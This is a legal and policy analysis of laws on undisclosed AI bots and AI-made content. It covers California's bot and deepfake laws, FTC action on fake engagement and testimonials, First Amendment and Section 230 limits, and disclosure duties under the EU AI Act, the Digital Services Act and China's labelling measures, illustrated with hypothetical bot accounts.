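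A state without a bot law may still be able to act against undisclosed bots. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that attorneys general may treat them as unfair or deceptive under general consumer law, though it considers the merits of such claims questionable. The claims would be strongest where a false identity affected a purchase.

From 2027, California will also require large platforms to help users identify AI-made media. AB 853 added these duties to SB 942, an AI transparency law. ungovr's *California* lists both laws among the state's rules on AI content. Large AI providers have to embed hidden information in the images, video and audio their tools create. Platforms will have to look for this information, tell users when it indicates that content came from AI, and avoid knowingly removing it.

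This could expose Dana's AI-made portrait without anyone investigating her, but not her written complaints about the hospital, because the rules don't cover text. It also won't work if her operator makes the portrait with a private model that embeds nothing.

### Federal action against fake influence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted without relying on a definition of a bot. Its best-known case concerned Devumi, a company that sold fake followers. A New York Times investigation, used in the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2018 analysis, estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts copied names, photographs or other details from real people.

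Proskauer's *Get All of Your Bots in a Row* (2019) reports that the attorneys general of New York and Florida announced settlements with sellers of fake followers, likes and views in January 2019. The FTC followed in October with a settlement that banned Devumi's owner from selling fake social media influence. It included a $2.5 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended once the owner paid $250,000. None of these cases required SB 1001, which had been in force for only three months when the FTC announced its settlement. General laws against deceptive business practices were enough because Devumi had a brand, customers and an identifiable owner.

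In 2024, the FTC turned some of this approach into a nationwide rule on reviews and testimonials. The rule prohibits selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, likes or views from bots or accounts that don't belong to real people. It applies if the seller or buyer knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on companies that knowingly break the rule.

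The FTC's rule covers fake engagement, which SB 1001 handles badly. A purchased like contains no statement, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it deceived anyone about the content of a communication. The FTC's rule treats the fake popularity itself as the deception. It targets businesses like the sellers who supplied the NATO researchers with fake engagement, but the FTC would have to identify them and bring them before a US court.

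The same rule can apply to Dana. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. If a manufacturer pays the marketing firm for Dana's story about using its blood pressure monitor on her ward, the firm is selling a testimonial that is false in both respects, even if an employee approved and posted it. The manufacturer could also be liable if it knew, or should have known, that Dana was invented.

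The FTC still has to find the firm, and its rule applies to Dana only while she is selling a product. The rule would not apply if she spent the next six months complaining about hospital policy, or if the football fan praised a candidate.

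## What the US Constitution and Section 230 allow

Reddit can ban undisclosed bots without proving that they harm anyone, because the First Amendment's protection of speech restricts governments but not private companies. If California ordered the same ban, a judge might strike it down.

A state that wants bots disclosed can put the duty on their operators or on platforms. Requiring operators to disclose them raises the question of when a government may compel speech. Requiring platforms to find bots raises a similar question and also conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

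### When a state can make operators disclose

A law that requires an operator to write "this account is a bot" compels speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charity. The Court treated compelled speech as equivalent to compelled silence. But it added in a footnote that a state may require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. That helps defenders of bot laws, because a bot label also tells people only what kind of speaker is addressing them.

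*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) is less favourable to disclosure laws. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centres to post a notice that they were unlicensed. The notice was true and concerned only the speaker's status, but the Court still ruled against the requirement. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and the centres might have had to print the notice in as many as 13 languages.

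How much a state has to prove depends on the kind of speech. The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) sets out the main standards.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Required statements in commercial speech that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny, as in *Central Hudson* (1980) | Most other limits on commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule that serves it without going much further than needed |
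| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that depend on what is said, including most compelled non-commercial speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a transaction. In close cases, courts consider whether the speech is an advertisement, mentions a particular product and has an economic motive. Courts would therefore probably apply only the *Zauderer* test to a label on Dana's recommendation of a blood pressure monitor. The football fan's praise for a candidate is political speech, even if someone pays the operator for it, so courts could apply strict scrutiny to a label on that praise.

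A state could defend an election label by comparing it to the required notices of who paid for a political advertisement. The Supreme Court upheld those notices in *Citizens United* (2010) under a standard less demanding than strict scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that bot labels must pass at least intermediate scrutiny. No court appears to have decided which standard applies to a general bot label.

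### EFF's objections to a universal label

In 2018, EFF argued that "talking to a bot that you think is a human" is not enough harm to justify compelled speech. On this view, the state must identify further harm, such as a rigged election or a defrauded customer. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) supports that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false.

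EFF also defended bots that need to conceal what they are, including a satirical bot that pokes fun at people who can't resist arguing, even with a machine. Some artists make work that depends on the audience not knowing whether a person is behind it. The Knight essay questions whether such an artist could communicate the same idea any other way. This matters because intermediate scrutiny can require a law to leave speakers good alternatives.

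Another objection is that labeling rules could threaten anonymous political speech, which the Supreme Court has long protected. A label doesn't reveal who runs an account, but EFF expected enforcement to do so, because people wrongly labeled as bots would have to prove they were human and platforms might demand their identity. This objection is weaker now that a passkey can show that someone is present without revealing a name, but a passkey can't show who wrote a post. If a law depended on whether AI wrote a post, the engineer who drafts with a chatbot might have to hand over her notes to contest a label.

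The Knight essay adds that a compulsory label can lead to removal on platforms whose own terms ban bots. On those platforms, a state law that required only a label would have the same effect as a ban, because operators who obeyed it could lose their accounts.

EFF accepted that narrower rules could be constitutional, particularly for bots used at scale to win votes. It called it a "crucial victory" when California limited SB 1001 to sales and elections. EFF objected again in 2025, when AB 410 proposed labels for nearly all bots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, EFF argued that a requirement not limited to malicious or deceptive chatbots served no significant interest.

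### Whose speech is it?

The committee called EFF's position debatable. It conceded that a bot with prewritten answers delivers its programmer's message. But it argued that a language model's output is less closely tied to any human, because programmers don't write the model's rules or know exactly what it will produce. It also pointed out that AB 410 would have let a bot discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements.

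The committee relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects people who decide to remove certain posts and build an algorithm to carry out that decision. She was less sure about a platform that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, because a person may not have made the expressive choice. The committee applied this reasoning to AI that writes posts. But Barrett was raising questions for future cases, and no other justice joined her concurrence.

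Scholars disagree about how far the argument goes. The committee quotes Cass Sunstein, who says that AI, like a toaster, has no First Amendment rights, but warns that restricting it may still violate the rights of humans. Lawrence Lessig sees a continuum on which a machine's speech can eventually no longer be attributed to its coders. Peter Salib's article is titled "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech".

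The committee also quotes Eugene Volokh and his coauthors, who write that AI programs have "no self to express", which makes them sound more sympathetic to regulation than they are. Their article leans towards protecting AI output, because AI users have rights to speak and to listen. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article about the 2018 bill, goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects AI speech itself. Lamo and Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that disclosure laws fit poorly with the aims states give for them, and could provide a framework for censorship by companies and other governments.

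The committee's argument works better for a chatbot with no set message than for the football fan, whose operator chose the candidate, the praise and the persona, and left only the wording to the model. That arrangement resembles Barrett's example of an algorithm that carries out a human decision. The label would also compel the operator to speak, whatever the legal status of the model's output. The committee accepted that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the bill would affect that person's rights.

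A foreign operator has a weaker claim because, as Barrett notes, foreign people and companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. But their American readers do, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political material from abroad.

### Recent rulings on deepfakes

California's AB 2839 prohibited certain deceptive audio and video about elections and let anyone who received such content sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal district judge John Mendez struck down the law. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but found that the law was too vague and did not use the least restrictive means of doing so.

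AB 2839 punished content that could harm a candidate but not content that flattered one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. A bot-labeling rule that applied equally to a candidate's supporters and opponents would avoid that problem. California also compared AB 2839 to fraud law, but the judge rejected the comparison because fraud requires reliance or actual injury. A state that calls its bot law a fraud law could lose for the same reason if the law requires proof only of an intent to deceive.

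Minnesota's laws have lasted longer, though courts have not endorsed them. Its 2023 law bans deepfakes meant to influence elections. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a judge denied X an early ruling against the law because X had not shown that the law could harm the company. Two months later, a federal appeals court left the law in force despite a state legislator's challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the legislator had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction.

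Delay also hurt xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification". The company sued five days before the ban took effect in August 2026, and the court twice refused to block it. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the judge's view that a company fearing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. These rulings offer little guidance on whether a state can require bot labels.

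### Platforms as editors

*Moody* arose from laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to a feed such as Facebook's. It compared those choices to a newspaper's selection of articles and a parade organiser's selection of marchers.

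The First Amendment protects private enforcement against AI accounts. If Texas liked Dana's views on hospitals and required Facebook to keep her in its main feed for that reason, Facebook would have a strong defence. The protection has limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court once let a state require a shopping centre to admit students handing out pamphlets. The *Moody* majority distinguished that case because the shopping centre was not expressing anything itself.

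Barrett's doubts matter here because only five justices, including her, joined the part of the opinion about feeds. As the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes, she suggested that the First Amendment might not fully protect some kinds of curation, such as an algorithm that shows users only what it predicts they will like. A platform that lets a language model decide which accounts seem "inauthentic" may therefore have a weaker First Amendment claim than one whose staff write a detailed rule. Barrett also asked whether foreign control of a platform's moderation might matter.

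An August 2026 ruling may narrow the protection further. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California in the case, reports that a judge rejected arguments by Google, TikTok and Meta that "addictive" features of their feeds are protected speech. The case concerned a law on feeds for minors, so it doesn't establish that a state may control which accounts a platform removes.

*Moody* also doesn't settle whether a state may force a platform to remove or label bots. The majority objected to Texas's aim of changing the balance of viewpoints, but said many other interests could justify regulating platforms. Preventing deception is a different aim, but an order to label a suspected bot would make the platform state something it might not believe, and an order to remove the account would override its choice of whom to host.

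### Reports to the state

A state could instead make platforms report on their own enforcement. California tried this with AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. A company that left out required information could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

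In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that the provisions on these categories were probably unconstitutional. The state argued that it was only asking for transparency about existing policies, but the court answered that a company would have to reveal its opinions on contentious subjects, such as whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the provisions broader than necessary. It suggested that consumers could still learn something useful if a company disclosed whether it moderated a category, without having to define it, or published a sample of removed posts. The court did not promise that either alternative would be constitutional.

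The court also left open whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe their enforcement systems without reference to particular categories. That leaves states some room to require reports on bots. A state could ask Reddit how many accounts it challenged, how many passed and how many appeals succeeded. These are facts about a process, which Reddit could provide without defining disinformation. The state would be on weaker ground if it asked which political campaigns Reddit considered inauthentic. Statistics aren't automatically safe, since the ruling also covered AB 587's figures on flagged posts, which companies had to sort by category.

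### What Section 230 blocks

Section 230 protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides, and it protects good-faith decisions to remove material the platform considers objectionable. It also overrides conflicting state laws.

A voter fooled by the football fan usually can't hold Facebook liable for the fan's posts, and the engineer will usually lose if she sues over a mistaken removal. Facebook can therefore enforce its bot rules strictly, loosely or not at all.

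Operators generally don't get this protection for their own posts. Dana's firm creates her posts, so it can't treat them as information from someone else. It might argue that the model's developer wrote them, but the firm chose the persona and the message, and Section 230 treats anyone who helps create content as responsible for it. A platform that runs its own bots has the same problem.

California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against the law in August 2025. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) states that the law violates Section 230 and that this federal statute pre-empts, or overrides, it. The judge did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

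Courthouse News reports that the initial ruling on AB 2655 covered only X and Rumble, two platforms that had sued. California later agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers.

Reporting duties have a better chance of surviving a Section 230 challenge. In the AB 587 case, the trial judge found no conflict with Section 230 because a company would be liable for failing to make a report, not for how it moderated posts. The Ninth Circuit reversed on free-speech grounds and did not decide the Section 230 question.

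### Three model laws

Suppose a state is choosing among three laws. The first punishes anyone who knowingly passes off an AI account as human to get money from someone, if that person relies on the deception and suffers a loss. The second requires every bot that could pass for human to disclose that it is a bot. The third requires platforms to investigate each reported bot within 72 hours, a duty that California dropped from SB 1001.

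| Model law | Who has the duty | First Amendment risk | Section 230 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fraud rule | Operator | Low | Low |
| Universal bot label | Operator | Low for sales; high for politics, satire and art | Low |
| 72-hour duty to investigate | Platform | High if the platform must label or remove | High |

The fraud rule is the safest because the First Amendment has never protected fraud, and the operator is responsible for its own deception. But like the FTC's rule on testimonials, it would cover Dana only when she is selling something, and it would not cover the football fan's political posts.

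SB 1001 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than this model because it doesn't require reliance or loss. Its commercial half is still fairly secure, since misleading commercial speech gets little protection. The election half could face strict scrutiny, but it is more likely to survive than AB 2839 because it treats all candidates alike, requires knowing deception and lets an operator avoid liability by disclosing the bot.

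The universal label would cover the football fan account whatever it talked about, but it would also cover the satirist and the artist. A challenger might still struggle to get the whole law struck down. Under *Moody*, a court has to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its legitimate ones, and a universal label would apply to a huge number of shop and customer service bots. More likely, the law would survive for those bots, while artists and political speakers would win exemptions case by case. A state could avoid much of that litigation by requiring labels only on bots used in trade, as Maine does.

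The 72-hour duty is the most vulnerable. Its defenders could point out that the original SB 1001, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, required a platform to determine "whether or not" to label or remove a bot. Read literally, that wording would let a platform investigate and then do nothing. But if the state can penalise a platform for leaving a bot up, the law looks much like AB 2655. If it can't, the platform can comply with paperwork alone, though the duty to review users' accounts on demand would still invite a challenge under Section 230.

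### Whether federal law overrides state disclosure laws

No federal measure appears to override state laws that require operators to disclose bots. Section 230 blocks many duties on platforms but largely does not affect these laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

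An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid agency rule issued under powers Congress had already granted, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A federal standard for AI models might leave bot laws untouched, because those laws regulate the people who run accounts, not the companies that develop the models.

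## Disclosure duties in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes a general duty to disclose AI in conversation. Unlike California's law, it applies even without a sale, an election or an intent to deceive. A similar duty in the United States would face years of constitutional challenges. China has gone further than the EU in one respect since September 2025, by requiring platforms to look for AI-made content themselves and label what they suspect.

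### How Article 50 divides the work

The AI Act puts some duties on the provider, the party that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It puts others on the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
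|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter labels for evident art, fiction or satire |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

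Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are mostly exempt as well.

Authorities' main guide to interpreting these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved the content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

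### Bots and agents that talk to people

The provider's duty to inform people covers AI systems that can hold an exchange with them, and the guidelines list bots on social networks as an example. One message and one reply count as an exchange, even if the AI sends the first message. The duty therefore covers the football fan in account D but not the river-level bot, because a script that posts a number every hour holds no exchange and probably isn't an AI system.

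The exception for obvious AI applies only if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The guidelines interpret this narrowly, requiring that an average member of the audience have almost no doubt. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A provider can't rely on the exception if the general public, including children and older people, can use the system and may not recognise it as AI. The football fan's provider therefore couldn't argue that everyone expects bots in Facebook comments.

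Each person must get a clear notice no later than their first interaction with the system. A clause in the terms of service, invisible metadata or the word "assistant" is not enough. A line in the football fan's profile probably isn't either, because under the guidelines a notice must not be easy to miss. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused. California's AB 410 would have imposed a similar duty to answer truthfully.

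AI agents have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Because a provider often can't predict whom an agent will meet, the guidelines say that agents should be built and instructed to disclose themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to deal with a person. The guidelines also suggest that agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, an idea similar to Adler and colleagues' proposal for agents that openly identify themselves.

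If a consultancy runs an account that poses as a football fan, readers would learn much more from the consultancy's name than from a bot label. But the duty to name the operator has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. It also conflicts with anonymous speech. A dissident who openly used an agent to answer questions about police violence would apparently have to disclose who runs it, and the guidelines' passage on agents makes no exception for such cases.

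This duty probably does not apply to Dana because an employee approves her replies. The duty covers only direct interaction, which excludes AI answers "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". But the guidelines warn providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure, so Dana's operator would have a much weaker case if the employee approved replies in bulk and software sent them.

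### Labels for invented faces and public-interest text

Dana's portrait is a bigger problem for the marketing firm that operates her, because the firm would have to label it and her videos as deepfakes under the AI Act. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. Dana is an invented nurse, but the European Commission considers it enough that the person could plausibly exist, and it expressly includes realistic AI-generated personas.

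A court could reject this reading, since the word "existing" would then exclude little more than things like dragons and flying humans. The Commission argues that invented people can deceive as effectively as copies of real ones. That is true of Dana, but a judge may give more weight to the law's wording than to its purpose.

If the reading stands, influencers like Dana can't claim the lighter rules for art and fiction. In one of the guidelines' examples, a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product in a video that only shows what the product does. The company that runs the influencer needs a standard label. The company, not its employee, is responsible as the deployer. A manufacturer that commissions the campaign without deciding how the company uses AI is not a deployer either. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on testimonials is stricter here because it can also apply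 to the manufacturer.

The disclosure duty for text covers AI-written posts that inform a fairly large, open audience about politics, public services, health, consumer safety or other matters of public debate. It covers Dana's complaints about the hospital. Advertising copy is usually exempt, but the guidelines make an exception for claims about subjects such as health, so her praise for a blood pressure monitor may need a label too. The duty doesn't cover very short comments that convey no real facts or opinions.

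The exception for human review applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Correcting grammar or giving quick approval isn't enough. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

Dana's operator would struggle to meet either condition. The employee knows little about nursing and can't verify what happened on a ward that Dana never worked on. Publicly taking editorial responsibility would reveal that a marketing firm runs the account. AB 410's exemption for human oversight had no such conditions.

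Even so, a label on text shows only that AI wrote it. If the firm added "written with AI" to Dana's complaints but left her portrait unlabelled, readers might conclude that a busy nurse had used a chatbot. They would need a label on the portrait to learn that the nurse herself may be invented, and an account with a cartoon or no profile picture wouldn't need that label.

The engineer is in a better position. If she posts about football for fun, she isn't a deployer. If she writes about unsafe bridges to attract clients, she is acting professionally on a matter of public interest. But she knows the subject and publishes under her own name, so she can leave out the label if she checks the text properly. Changing a sentence or two without checking the claims would not be enough.

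The chatbot's provider may separately have to mark her text so that software can recognise it as AI output. The guidelines exempt translation and light polishing, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Turning rough Portuguese notes into fluent English could count as either. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

| Account | Must people learn they are interacting with AI? | Does the operator have to label anything? |
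|---|---|---|
| A: declared river-level bot | No | No |
| B: engineer drafting with AI | No, because she sends the posts herself | Public-interest text, if she posts professionally without a real review |
| C: Dana, with human approval | Probably not | Her portrait and videos, and her posts about the hospital |
| D: unsupervised football fan | Yes | Political posts and realistic AI media, if the operator acts professionally |

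A volunteer who runs the football fan account as a hobby has no duty to label its posts, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. Under the guidelines, this exemption even covers people who privately make deepfakes and spread them on social media. A campaign that relied on volunteers could exploit this gap, although anyone acting on behalf of a professional organisation falls under that organisation's duties.

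A separate exemption covers systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The guidelines' example is a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in spoken conversation. The Zurich experiment took place before Article 50 applied, but a team running a similar experiment now might argue that the exemption covers it. Ethical and data protection rules would still apply. The team's promise not to deceive people outside the study would also matter, because the disclosure duties apply to any other use of the same system.

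### Who provides an invented football fan?

The duty to inform people falls on the provider, so whether the operator of account D has it depends on how they built the agent.

| How the operator gets the agent | Who is probably the provider? |
|---|---|
| Subscribes to a finished agent and gives it instructions | The company that sells the agent |
| Builds an agent on a general model, in-house | The operator |
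| Retrains an existing system and runs it under their own name | The operator, for the new system |

Article 50 expressly applies only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models they are built on. The developer of a free, open model that isn't a complete system has no duty under the article, though the Commission encourages such developers to build in transparency measures. IntelEye, which built its agents on the Chinese model DeepSeek, would probably be both provider and deployer if it aimed them at Europeans. Being based in Tel Aviv would not exempt it, because the Act also covers foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU, unless that use was unforeseeable.

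The definition of a provider may contain a loophole. It refers to someone who puts a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and a covert operator uses neither, so an operator could argue that a nameless agent has no provider. The guidelines' example of in-house development does not address this case, because it involves a company that openly runs its own chatbot. A court would probably resist a reading that benefits operators who hide their identity, but it would have to deal with the wording.

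A more practical gap arises when someone uses a finished agent, because Article 50 puts no general duty on deployers to leave a disclosure in place. Suppose someone subscribes to a commercial agent and tells it to flirt with strangers on X for money, using photographs stolen from a real person. The company that sells the agent must design it to disclose that it is AI, whoever its users are. If the subscriber finds a prompt that suppresses the disclosure, the company may have to fix the product. The subscriber doesn't appear to have broken Article 50, because the messages don't inform the public about anything and the photographs aren't AI-made. Fraud or privacy law may still apply.

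Many platforms only host posts, which makes them neither providers nor deployers under the AI Act, so they aren't liable under it for leaving an undisclosed bot online. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve labels and invisible marks. If Dana's text carries an invisible mark that survives copying, Instagram could detect it even though a person pasted in the post.

### Fines and enforcers

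A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so if Dana's firm has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. California's penalties could be higher, but its law probably doesn't cover Dana.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the article. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model, such as a large AI developer's own chatbot. Anyone can complain to a national authority, even if the bot did not deceive them, and the authority can also act without a complaint.

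This arrangement comes from product safety law, which works best when the manufacturer is named on the product. An authority can ask a chatbot company how it informs users, but to fine whoever runs the football fan account, it first has to identify them, usually from the platform's login and payment records. Article 50 doesn't remove that difficulty, though it gives the authority a clearer offence than SB 1001 gives a Californian prosecutor, because the authority doesn't have to prove intent.

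No fine for an undisclosed social media bot appears to have been announced in the first four months. That is too short to judge the article, because investigations take time and the marking duty only began to apply to existing systems in December.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, regulates platforms directly. Platforms must enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, but the DSA doesn't require them to ban undisclosed AI accounts. If Instagram prohibits deceptive identities, it can't enforce that rule only against personas that support one political party.

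Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account must give the user reasons, including whether it used automated means. This rules out most shadowbans. The law makes an exception for high-volume deceptive commercial content, so platforms can still hide spam without alerting the spammer. A user whom a large platform mistakes for a bot can complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body.

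Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. This addresses the main weakness of removal counts, but the DSA doesn't require a separate error rate for fake accounts, so a platform can report good overall accuracy while its bot detector flags thousands of real people.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated use of their services, and take reasonable measures against them. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and approved researchers can request internal data. Platforms can choose from a list of measures, one of which is to prominently mark realistic fake images, audio and video. The European Commission notes that this measure also covers fakes made without AI, and that the marks AI providers embed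 can help platforms find those made with it. The listed measures don't include labels for AI-written text.

The duty on risks lets the Commission challenge a platform even when it follows its own weak rules perfectly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission accused TikTok in November of breaching this duty by failing to properly analyse and reduce risks from its video feed, some of which TikTok had identified in its own assessments. These preliminary findings concern content about self-harm and body image. TikTok can still contest them, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if they are confirmed. The Commission could make a similar case about fake accounts, and the NATO researchers' results for TikTok would be useful evidence.

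The DSA bars authorities from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. The Commission can require better measures against a known risk, but it can't order Facebook to examine every comment for signs of AI.

There is also little sign yet that the DSA has made enforcement effective. When the NATO researchers ran their latest test in late 2025, the DSA's risk duties had applied to the first very large platforms for more than two years, yet Facebook and Instagram still left most of the fake accounts online. Removal rates had improved since 2024, but the test can't show how much of that was due to the law, because the platforms' detection systems and the sellers' methods may also have changed.

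### The decision against X

The Commission has come closest to ruling on fake accounts in a case about X's blue checkmark. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the Commission found the paid checkmark deceptive because it exposed users to impersonation and other scams. The Commission also found that X's advertising archive was inadequate and that the company failed to give researchers access to public data.

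Twitter originally used the checkmark for accounts whose identity it had confirmed. Under Musk's ownership, anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The DSA doesn't require X to verify its users, but it prohibits deceptive design, so X's offence was the misleading checkmark rather than a failure to remove fake accounts.

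BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X has since renamed its "verified" users "premium" users. The change removes a false claim but adds no information about who runs an account. Someone posting as an invented nurse can still buy a checkmark, and readers who remember its old meaning may trust the account more.

The other two breaches may matter more for finding AI accounts, because outsiders need data to check what X removes. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, even though the Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor will check the results.

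X and Musk are also challenging the fine at the EU's General Court (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). The US Justice Department backed the challenge, and in September the EU said it would keep pursuing the fine (France 24, *The EU vows to pursue a €120 million fine on X*, 2026). President Trump had called the penalty censorship, and within weeks of the decision the US State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including a former European commissioner. Enforcing disclosure rules against an American platform can thus strain diplomatic relations in a way that a case against a small marketing firm would not.

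The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, so the decision on the checkmark took nearly two years. The same investigation also covers X's measures against information manipulation, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. That part is much more relevant to accounts like the football fan, but the Commission had not completed the investigation when it accepted X's plan.

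### China's labels for suspected AI content

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

Companies that offer AI generation services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to the file metadata. A hidden label records that the content is AI-made and identifies the service that made it. People who post AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

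Platforms then have to check what users publish. The label they add depends on the evidence.

| What the platform finds | Label it must add |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file's metadata | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

The third category is the main contrast with the EU. A European platform that fails to notice an AI-written post has not broken Article 50, while a Chinese platform has to act on its own suspicion. The Chinese rule helps with uncooperative operators. It also requires the platform to use detectors, because metadata usually disappears when someone pastes text into a post, as Dana's employee does.

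Flags are more likely to be correct in this task than in finding undisclosed AI accounts. Suppose AI wrote 30% of a platform's posts, about the share that Pangram flagged among short posts on LinkedIn. A detector that finds 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human posts would have a precision of about 97%, compared with 8% in the earlier example, where AI accounts were rare. A mistaken "suspected" label also does less damage than a suspension, though it could still harm a writer whose income depends on readers' trust.

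However, the better figure is for an easier question. The label indicates how someone made a post, not whether its supposed author exists. The Measures lack the EU's exception for human review, so the engineer would have to declare her AI text even if she checked every claim. If a third of all posts carry the label, readers may stop paying attention to it.

Other Chinese rules require platforms to check users' real identities before letting them post, usually through a phone number registered to a named person. Under rules from 2022, platforms must also verify the qualifications of people who register accounts to produce content in fields such as healthcare, and mark those accounts. An account posing as a nurse should fail that check if the platform applies it. Reddit's human verification doesn't include such a check. However, the Chinese rules also mean that a real nurse can't criticise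 her hospital without the platform, and potentially the state, being able to identify her.

China's labelling measures set no fines, so the authorities punish violations under other laws. The regulator also directs political censorship. The power to investigate "suspected" AI posts could therefore be used to find unwelcome authors as well as bots, and people in China have little chance of challenging its use in court.

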